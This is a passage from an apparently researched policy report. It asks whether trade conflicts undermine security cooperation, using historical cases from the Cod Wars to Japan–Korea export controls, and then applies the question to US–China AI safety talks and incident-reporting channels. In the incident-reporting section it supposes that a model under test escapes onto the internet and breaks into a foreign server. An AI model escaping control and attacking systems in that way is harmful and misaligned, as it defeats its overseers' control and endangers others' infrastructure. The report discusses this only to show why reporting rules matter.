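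On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes a chip's pattern; hydrogen fluoride, a gas for etching; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into smartphone displays. Exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence, but from 4 July they needed individual licences, according to CISTEC (2019), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. On 28 August Japan also took South Korea off its list of most trusted destinations, according to the accounting firm EY (2019). The trade ministry said that "relations of trust" between the countries had suffered significant harm, as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea*.

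The trade in the three chemicals was small but hard to replace. The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history* reports that South Korea imported $144 million of them from Japan in the first five months of 2019, while its chip exports were worth more than $100 billion in 2018. Japan supplied 94 per cent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its photoresist and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride.

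South Korea responded by announcing on 22 August 2019 that it would leave a military intelligence pact with Japan. The two countries had used the pact since 2016 to exchange intelligence directly, mainly about North Korea. It renewed automatically every year unless one side gave 90 days' notice. The South Korean government argued that it made no sense to share military secrets with a country that claimed not to trust it. Without the pact, the two armed forces would have had to go back to passing intelligence through the United States.

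The notice period gave the United States three months to persuade South Korea to stay in the pact. The American defence secretary, Mark Esper, flew to Seoul in mid-November to argue for it, and on 22 November, hours before the pact was due to expire, South Korea suspended its exit. It also paused a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization, and Japan agreed to resume talks on export controls. A month later Japan again allowed bulk licences covering three years of photoresist supplies, but kept the restrictions on the other two chemicals (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

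The economic damage was too limited to explain the crisis. Japan kept granting licences, and by the end of August it had approved two shipments of photoresist and one of hydrogen fluoride (Kim, 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that the controls sharply reduced Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, but not of the other two chemicals. South Korea depended on Japan most for those two, so Japan seems never to have used its strongest leverage.

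The quarrel over wartime history is the better explanation, although Japan denied that its controls were retaliation and said it was worried about how South Korea handled sensitive goods. The two navies had also argued in December 2018 over whether a South Korean destroyer had aimed its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. The end of the dispute supports this explanation, because it followed a change of government in Seoul, while the chemicals were no less important to chipmakers than in 2019. In March 2023 the new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a Korean foundation pay the forced labourers. Japan revoked its controls on the three chemicals that month, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan*, and South Korea fully restored the intelligence pact.

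The case is mildly encouraging for the supplier coalition, which includes both countries. It also shows the value of a notice period, which the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools lack.

### The Cod Wars, 1958–76

Iceland, which has no armed forces, agreed in May 1951 to a permanent American military presence (Jóhannesson, 2004, *To the Edge of Nowhere*). From the base at Keflavík, the United States could watch Soviet ships and submarines entering the Atlantic. Icelanders made their living mainly from fishing, and between 1958 and 1976 their governments extended the waters reserved for Icelandic boats from 4 nautical miles to 12, then 50, then 200. Each time, British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit and the Royal Navy came to protect them.

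*The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) traces these disputes through Icelandic and British archives, beginning with an earlier one in which a sanction against an ally helped the common adversary. When Iceland claimed a 4-mile fishing limit in 1952, the British fishing industry refused to take its fresh fish. Iceland looked for other customers, and in 1953 it became the first NATO country to sign a long-term trade agreement with the Soviet Union, which soon became one of its main trading partners. The embargo lasted until 1956, but Iceland kept the limit.

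In the summer of 1958 Iceland's prime minister and foreign minister threatened to leave NATO and expel the American forces if British warships entered Iceland's new 12-mile fishing zone. Britain sent its frigates in as soon as the zone took effect on 1 September. Iceland stayed in the alliance but kept repeating the threat. By 1960 those making it included Bjarni Benediktsson, who had signed the NATO treaty for Iceland and was one of its firmest supporters. Prime Minister Ólafur Thors told his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but that if Iceland gave way, the communists would take over its government.

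In February 1961 Britain accepted, with some changes, Iceland's offer from before the dispute, a 12-mile limit with three years for British trawlers to adjust. In return Iceland promised not to extend the limit further without agreement and accepted that either side could take future disputes to the International Court of Justice. The British foreign secretary and fisheries minister said that NATO's position in the North Atlantic mattered more than the trawler owners of the Humber, the estuary where much of the fleet was based.

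Iceland's left-wing government, elected in 1971, later claimed a 50-mile fishing limit. The minister for fisheries deliberately described the limit and the American base in Iceland as separate matters. Guðmundsson considers this clever, because Icelanders would connect the two themselves once British warships appeared. After the navy arrived in May 1973, Icelanders asked why a base that was supposed to protect them did nothing when a NATO member rammed their coastguard. In the autumn NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates on condition that Icelandic leaders came to London. A two-year agreement then allowed British trawlers to catch up to 130,000 tons of cod a year.

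The agreement was also meant to end European restrictions on imports of Icelandic fish, but these stayed in force because Iceland hadn't settled a similar dispute with West Germany. When Britain offered trade concessions for fishing rights in 1975, the Icelandic foreign minister remembered this and was unpersuaded. If a country fails to deliver its side of a linked bargain, even because of another country's veto, its later offers carry less weight.

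The last dispute, over Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit, was the most dangerous. Britain's fishing industry was already suffering from rising costs, low prices and overfishing, and the government wanted a few more years of Icelandic cod to help it adjust. The navy used 20 to 30 frigates in the two conflicts of the 1970s, a considerable part of the fleet intended for the Soviet threat. In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations, which Guðmundsson calls the only such break between NATO members during the Cold War. The United States had avoided taking sides for years, but in May it pressed Britain to give in. Britain accepted a deal that let 30 trawlers fish for six months and then ended nearly 570 years of British fishing off Iceland.

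The threat to the base helped Iceland most clearly in 1961, when British ministers said they were settling for the sake of the alliance. The evidence that it helped in 1976 is weaker. Guðmundsson attributes the British surrender to the coming international rule on 200-mile zones, which Britain could no longer oppose. That year, the British leaders Harold Wilson and James Callaghan also told the West German chancellor that their allies overrated Iceland's military importance. Vasquez and Owsiak find that domestic politics encouraged both democracies to escalate in 1971–73, and Guðmundsson stresses the influence of trawler owners in the Conservative Party and of unions in the Labour Party.

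NATO held together through the Cod Wars because Iceland never carried out its threat to leave the alliance and close the US base at Keflavik. It didn't have to, since Britain kept giving way on fishing limits. The Netherlands has an equally irreplaceable asset in ASML, so it too could get concessions from a much larger ally by threatening to cooperate less. But the United States could do little to Iceland without endangering its own base, whereas it can cut ASML off from parts made in California.

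### Reactor sales after the oil shock, 1974–78

Unlike Britain and Iceland, which fought over fish, the makers of nuclear reactors competed for customers, as ASML and its Japanese competitors might in a slump. A power reactor alone is poorly suited to making a bomb. The dangerous technologies are enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, because either can produce material for weapons.

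The oil shock of 1973 made developing countries more interested in nuclear power. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. West German companies particularly needed foreign orders because demand at home was falling and protesters opposed new plants.

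Offering sensitive nuclear technology helped suppliers win reactor orders. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight reactors in Brazil over 15 years and to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology, a combination American companies did not offer. The contract was worth about 12 billion marks, and the West German government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs. France had also agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

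In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium. The decision was commercial, but it alarmed West European governments and Japan, which depended on American fuel. According to Sarkar, it gave France and West Germany another reason to develop nuclear fuel technology themselves and sell it abroad.

The same governments were also trying to limit such sales. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created* traces the group's founding to that test. American officials had proposed talks between suppliers two months earlier, according to the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), but India's test made the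 proposal urgent.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed France, which had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because other exporters would have had little reason to hold back if a French competitor could take the order. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, won France over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. The group also left existing contracts, including those with Brazil and Pakistan, to talks between the governments concerned. In the autumn of 1975, the seven founders, including the Soviet Union, approved guidelines that were not legally binding but called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology and required international inspections for a list of items.

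The United States then had to deal with the contracts one by one. France refused to cancel its deal with Pakistan but said it would not object if the United States persuaded Pakistan to withdraw. If Pakistan cancelled, the French government would not have to compensate its own industry or appear to have obeyed the United States. South Korea had already given up its purchase of a similar French plant under American pressure in January 1976.

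The United States also rewarded France by relaxing other security controls. Kissinger advised President Ford to let an American company sell France a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme, and wrote in his memorandum that the sale could make France more cooperative on reactor exports. The administration also decided to let France sell reactors to the Soviet Union, which CoCom would otherwise have blocked. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. The contract with Pakistan ended in 1978, although the French company is believed to have handed over blueprints before then.

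West Germany was harder to influence. It relied on American military protection, so Washington saw less need to offer it anything in return for cooperating, and its nuclear industry consisted of many independent companies with friends in the economics and research ministries. West Germany stopped new sales of reprocessing plants in June 1977 but kept its contract with Brazil. To officials in Bonn, President Carter's decision to keep shipping nuclear fuel to India looked like a double standard, given his tough line on German exports.

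A smaller German sale shows how one supplier can undermine another's refusal to sell. After India's nuclear test, Canada and the United States refused to license compressors for an Indian heavy water plant. India turned to Borsig, a West Berlin company, and the West German government approved the sale in July 1975. After the United States, Britain and France objected, West Germany changed its rules and eventually stopped the deal. By then India no longer needed Borsig's compressors, because it was making progress on its own and a Czechoslovak company had supplied a similar plant. Sarkar calls American policy in these years a partial success, which seems fair.

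Historians disagree about how far the oil shock explains the German sales. *From Bonn with love*, a study based on German and Brazilian archives, argues that West Germany's motives were mostly domestic. Helmut Schmidt had become chancellor in May 1974 after a spy scandal brought down his predecessor, and he needed to show voters and unions that he could create jobs. The government also wanted a customer for the jet nozzle, an unproven enrichment method. But these motives were partly economic, and the oil shock had created the demand that made the contract possible. The shock probably added to an opportunity that the government had other reasons to take.

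Only one of the eight reactors planned for Brazil was built. Brazil had also wanted gas centrifuges, a better method of enrichment, but Britain and the Netherlands, which owned the technology jointly with West Germany, vetoed their export. Voluntary guidelines might not have stopped the sale. The suppliers' group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about how strict to be, but its guidelines remained in use. It began meeting again after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear programme.

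### Naval limits in the Depression, 1930–36

Most governments in the first three cases were allies or at least shared an interest in the arrangement. Naval limitation was a bargain between rivals, so it is closer to the truce between the United States and China.

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in Washington to hold their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller fleets for France and Italy, and to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this competition.

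In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and France and Italy joined them in postponing new battleships until the end of 1936. Wall Street had crashed six months earlier, and governments facing lower tax revenue were glad to delay replacing battleships, which they could otherwise have begun doing in 1931. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, was cutting public spending after returning the yen to the gold standard, and he wanted the savings. But the Depression can't have started the negotiations, because Britain sent out its invitations on 7 October 1929, more than two weeks before the crash, after months of talks with Washington.

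The treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. Japan's naval staff had demanded 70 per cent and accused Hamaguchi of overriding the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the following August.

A budget crisis had made building warships look wasteful in 1930, but as the Depression deepened, it also began to work against the naval treaty's limits. Poverty in the Japanese countryside discredited the politicians who had signed the treaty, and the army seized Manchuria in September 1931. Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo then revived the economy with borrowed money, much of which paid for arms. In the United States, President Roosevelt took $238 million from a public works programme in June 1933 to build warships, partly to create shipyard jobs at a time of mass unemployment. The United States was still below its treaty limits,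 and the new ships stayed within them, but they alarmed the Japanese navy.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a new conference in London it demanded the same naval limit as Britain and the United States. They refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that March, which limited the size of ships but not their number. The old limits expired at the end of 1936.

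Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) puts more weight on the Japanese navy than on the economy. It describes a group of officers who had resented the 60 per cent ratio since the Washington conference and who forced supporters of the treaties out of senior posts in 1933 and 1934. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) also treats the navy's ambitions as central. The timing supports this view, because Japan recovered from the Depression earlier than most countries and was growing quickly when it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

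Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, still tried to hold down military spending in 1935, and rebellious soldiers murdered him the following February. The Depression may have helped military officers gain power, but once they had it, the cost of an arms race no longer restrained them. A slump may not make the United States and China more restrained either, even if restraint would save money, unless the officials who want to save it win the argument within their governments.

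### The cases compared

| Case | Economic conflict or shock | What happened to the arrangement | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea, 2019–23 | Japanese controls on three chemicals | Seoul announced its exit from the intelligence pact, suspended it after three months and restored the pact in 2023 | Dispute over wartime forced labour; change of government in Seoul |
| Cod Wars, 1958–76 | Conflict over fishing grounds; struggling British fishing industry by 1975 | Iceland stayed in NATO and kept the American base; Britain gave way | New international rules on fishing zones; domestic politics in both countries |
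| Nuclear suppliers, 1974–78 | Oil shock; competition for reactor orders | Suppliers agreed on voluntary guidelines but protected some existing contracts | India's nuclear test led to the guidelines; German coalition politics encouraged the sales |
| Naval limitation, 1930–36 | The Depression | New limits in 1930, then collapse by the end of 1936 | Talks began before the crash; hostile officers gained control of the Japanese navy |

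In every case, the rival explanation accounts for at least as much of the outcome as the economic one. The economic conflict mostly affected when governments acted and what they could threaten, but it rarely explains why they wanted to act.

The United States helped hold the arrangement together in the three cases where it survived or took shape. It pressed South Korea to stay in the pact and Britain to give way on cod fishing, and it paid France to cooperate on reactors. In the first two disputes, it was an outsider with a strong interest in both sides. It can't easily play that role in the disputes over the MATCH Act and the new tariffs, because it is making the demands. No other member of the supplier coalition has comparable influence over both the US and Dutch governments.

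The four cases suggest this pattern but are too few to establish it, and they aren't fully independent. The later Cod Wars and the reactor sales happened in the same years, when relations with the Soviet Union were improving and the same American officials, including Henry Kissinger, were trying to manage quarrelsome allies.

### The disputes that nobody remembers

Four cases can't show how often a trade conflict damages a security arrangement, because people choose cases they have heard of. Suppose there were 100 trade disputes between security partners and ten of them ended the arrangement. If historians wrote about eight of those ten but only nine of the 90 that left the arrangement intact, a reader would find eight breakdowns in 17 cases, and almost half of the disputes would seem to have ended the arrangement when only one in ten did.

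Even the true figure wouldn't show that the disputes caused the breakdowns. We would also need to know how often similar arrangements fail without a trade dispute. If that rate were also one in ten, trade disputes would have made no difference.

Dramatic cases attract attention partly because they leave more records. When a government breaks off relations or sends frigates, historians can draw on newspaper reports, parliamentary debates and extensive files. An official who talks a minister out of linking a tariff to a military base may leave only a short note. The Siberian pipeline dispute became one of the best-known episodes of Cold War trade policy because the allies openly defied Washington. It is much more familiar than the many years when they licensed exports without a public quarrel.

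Trade disputes that left security arrangements intact are easy to find. The United States and Canada have argued over softwood lumber since the early 1980s, through several rounds of tariffs and lawsuits, while continuing to run NORAD, their joint air-defence command. In 1987 the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics over a computer chip dispute, and its forces stayed in Japan. Its 2018 tariffs on European steel, imposed on national security grounds, infuriated the countries affected, but none left NATO over them. Disputes like these could easily outnumber the famous ones, though nobody seems to have counted them.

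The selection of cases can also hide damage. A government that resents its partner may stay in an arrangement but share less intelligence, inspect fewer shipments or send junior officials to meetings. These changes don't cause a memorable crisis, so lists of breakdowns seldom include them. The details of West Germany's 1975 approval of Borsig's compressors are known only because diplomats discussed it in telegrams that later became public.

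## Whether safety cooperation depends on trade relations

A government in a trade dispute can stop attending AI safety talks and lose almost nothing, because no company's sales depend on them. Since 2022, however, disputes over Taiwan and a change of government in Washington have interrupted such talks between the United States and China more than tariffs have. The newest talks may be more exposed to trade disputes, because the two governments hold them as part of their trade negotiations.

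### Joint tests and a shared report

In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

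The network's main product is a series of joint tests. In the first, the institutes ran the same questions on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and found that small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, they tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. The third examined data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The results are not binding, but joint tests help governments learn whether their methods measure the same thing, which they need to know before relying on each other's tests.

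The second and third sets of results came out in June and July 2025, a few months after Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every other member in April. So a serious trade conflict didn't stop the technical work, although that work was inexpensive and partly under way already. The United States began to retreat from the political side of safety cooperation before the tariffs. In February 2025 it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A new administration with different views explains the American retreat better than any economic shock.

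The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce those risks. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate experts to advise its writers, who make no policy recommendations. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026, although it had backed the first. China backed the second edition. The trade truce between the two countries was in force at the time, so calm trade relations with Beijing are evidently not enough to bring Washington into wider safety work.

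The United States also kept a low profile at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in summer 2026, taking part at working level through an adviser from the White House science office, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently want help building their own AI more than they want tests of other countries' models, and export controls and tariffs directly affect their ability to build it.

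### A channel inside the trade talks

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and security officials led the talks, where China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, as Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed two months later, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

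The US and China returned to the issue in May 2026, when they agreed during Trump's visit to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, which Beijing then confirmed. According to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), one shared motive is the fear that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiate the trade truce, led the dialogue, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported.

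This arrangement gives talks on AI safety two advantages they lacked in Geneva. The negotiators have direct access to their presidents, and they already have to meet regularly because the truce keeps expiring. But a breakdown in trade talks could also end the AI dialogue. In October 2025, when China announced its broad controls on rare earths, Trump threatened to call off his meeting with Xi. A similar dispute now could lead either government to cancel a session on AI, even if neither had any complaint about AI. The negotiators could also start to treat safety measures as concessions to exchange for tariff cuts.

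After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, meant to keep serious ones from escalating. It also named a separate set of talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

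Bessent's speech on November 10 still left open whether the channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

An agreement to report AI incidents would need to specify which incidents to report and how soon. If an American model under test escaped onto the internet and broke into a server in Shanghai, Washington might not consider that serious enough to report, or might wait until its own investigators had finished, while Chinese officials wondered whether they were under attack. Existing hotlines between the two countries have failed because one side refused to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter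 shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

Chinese officials seem to have thought about this. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account linked to China's state broadcaster set out what the US-China AI dialogue in November might cover. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The account also called for consequences if a government failed to report. A person involved on the Chinese side said there had been too little time for specifics in September.

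### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Several accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November describe an agreement on AI, but they differ on what was agreed. The table shows who made each claim.

| Point | Who reported it | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xinhua, as Xi's own words | What either country would do |
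| "At least minimum guardrails" | Trump, on NBC, 19 November | What "minimum" means |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at the White House, 20 November | Their content and timetable |
| Humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI | Bessent, on CNBC, 20 November | How anyone would check |

The first point is the best documented because it comes from the official Chinese account, which *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV reported on the Chinese one.

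The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview in which Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) by BigGo Finance, a news aggregator. The next day he told reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Trump thus claimed an agreement on guardrails, but described it as something the two countries would do later. At the summit itself, he had promised not to allow rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology".

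Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a human has to do, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For example, they would have to decide whether an officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is involved enough.

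In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed a narrow principle about nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi may have extended that principle to all major military action in Shenzhen, but the only evidence for this is one official's television interview.

### The exchange promised for November

Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, as well as the direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days after the summit, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the session as due that month.

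Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. It may have happened quietly, since the Commerce Ministry did not mention the September session in public until after it was held, or it may have been delayed. UDN described the September commitment as a session in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would meet that deadline but miss the White House's. Bessent had also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which would let both governments claim they had kept their promise.

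The Board of Trade's agriculture group held its first talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), and China's Commerce Ministry announced them the next day. The talks finished just before Washington proposed its new tariffs on 25 November, while the date reported for the AI session came two days after the proposal. The fact that the farm talks went ahead therefore does not necessarily mean that the two governments put farm trade ahead of AI safety. If officials did postpone the AI session, possible reasons include the tariffs, the chip rule and ordinary delay.

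China's immediate response to the tariffs doesn't suggest that it will boycott safety talks. The Commerce Ministry's spokesman asked Washington to return to settling disputes through "dialogue and consultations", according to Voice of America. A government that wants to be seen as the more reasonable side has some reason to keep attending.

### Suspended talks as leverage

China has previously stopped security talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it suspended discussions on arms control and nuclear proliferation, which had begun only the previous November, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and the return of illegal immigrants.

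Most of those channels reopened. Climate talks resumed after about three months, and high-level military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the success of joint work on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His government had suspended both in 2022. Beijing seems to treat such talks as something it can suspend and resume, which limits the damage unless an emergency happens while they are suspended.

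Taiwan was the trigger in both years. Washington tightened its chip controls repeatedly between 2022 and 2024, but China still attended the Geneva talks during that period. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. A large arms sale to Taiwan would probably threaten the AI dialogue more than another round of tariffs would.

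Suspending talks puts pressure only on a government that wants them. When China left the nuclear arms talks in 2024, Washington was keen to discuss China's growing arsenal, while Beijing, whose arsenal was much smaller, had little to gain from openness. China has repeatedly asked for closer cooperation on AI, and since American companies build most of the strongest models, it would benefit from early warning if one of them went wrong. It would therefore lose more by leaving AI talks than it did by leaving the arms talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he might not mind very much if China left.

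In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for coordination on AI safety despite the new rule on rented chips. This is modest evidence that the dialogue can survive a dispute over chips, but agreeing to talk requires little of either government. A harder test would be an incident that one government had to report to the other during a trade fight.

### What rivals can safely share

Even rivals on good terms have reasons to keep some safety research to themselves. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examine whether working together in each field of research could advance dangerous capabilities, give away sensitive information or create openings for harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). For example, a visiting researcher with access to a company's computers might copy its model or plant a flaw in it.

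"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification methods check whether another party is telling the truth about its AI systems, for example by proving that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size. Both rivals need to trust such a method, so each has a reason to help design it and look for weaknesses. Shared protocols are common procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident, and a reporting form reveals almost nothing about how to build a model.

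By the same criteria, Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models is riskier. The two sides could safely discuss how many times to repeat a test or when to let outsiders run it. But a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen describes what such help would look like, and the results would reveal how advanced each country's models are. In the race model, competitors are less careful when they know how advanced their rivals are.

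The safest topics for cooperation are also among the least exposed to trade disputes. A form for reporting AI incidents has no commercial value, so neither the United States nor China would gain much by withholding it. Verification is more exposed, because some proposed methods depend on features built into the chips. A Chinese official who already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls would have to accept a device designed to report on its owner. The dispute over export controls could make that harder even if both governments wanted an agreement.

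### Why Europe postponed its rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies that make them must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can intervene. These duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The postponement became law in July 2026, The National Law Review reported.

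American pressure is an obvious possible explanation for the European Commission's reversal. In early July 2025, the Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but it changed its mind during the months when Washington was pressing it over trade. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Days after the Commission published its proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that looser digital rules could help them get lower steel tariffs.

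In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's weak competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Europe's standards bodies were also far behind on the technical standards that the Commission had asked them to write by the spring of 2025. Without those standards, a hospital supplier could not easily tell whether its product complied.

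The best way to separate the causes is to look at which duties the EU postponed. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish information about their training data and, for the most powerful models, assess serious risks. Most of the largest providers are American, and the American government had criticised the code of practice that explains these duties. They still took effect on time, a few days after the EU and the United States reached a trade deal. The postponed duties fall on a much wider group that includes European banks, employers and manufacturers. If the American government had chosen what to delay, it would probably have started with the rules for general-purpose models.

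European lobbying and late standards would therefore probably have been enough to cause the delay. American threats may still have made it easier for the Commission to reverse itself. Developers of text and image generators, many of them American, also got some extra time to label their output. European leaders were responding to a fear of missing the AI boom, not to a slump, and the trade conflict gave some of them another argument for a delay they already wanted.

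### Bank rules after a crisis

A crisis can also strengthen international standards. On an afternoon in June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne. Banks abroad had paid it German marks that day but did not receive the dollars they were owed in New York, where business had only just opened. By the end of the year the central banks of the ten leading economies had set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

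The committee can't pass laws, so each government writes the agreed standards into its own rules, as CoCom's members did. In 1975 the committee settled which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches, but it didn't agree until 1988 on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses before depositors suffer. The crisis therefore led to a forum within months, but to a demanding common standard only after 14 years.

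Even then, shared fear was only part of the reason. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted stricter rules after the Latin American debt crisis but didn't want American banks to lose business to Japanese ones. An international standard let them impose the cost on foreign banks too. The United States and Britain first agreed on a standard between themselves, which put pressure on Japan because its banks wanted to operate in London and New York. On this account, a crisis leads to a common standard if a country with a large market wants one for its own reasons. The United States has such market power over AI but currently shows little desire to use it for safety rules.

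The crisis of 2008 brought a faster response. In 2010 the committee raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. It began to weaken the package in 2013, when it relaxed a new rule on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold and gave them until 2019 to comply in full. The committee agreed the last part of the package in 2017, to take effect in 2022, but delayed it by a year during the pandemic.

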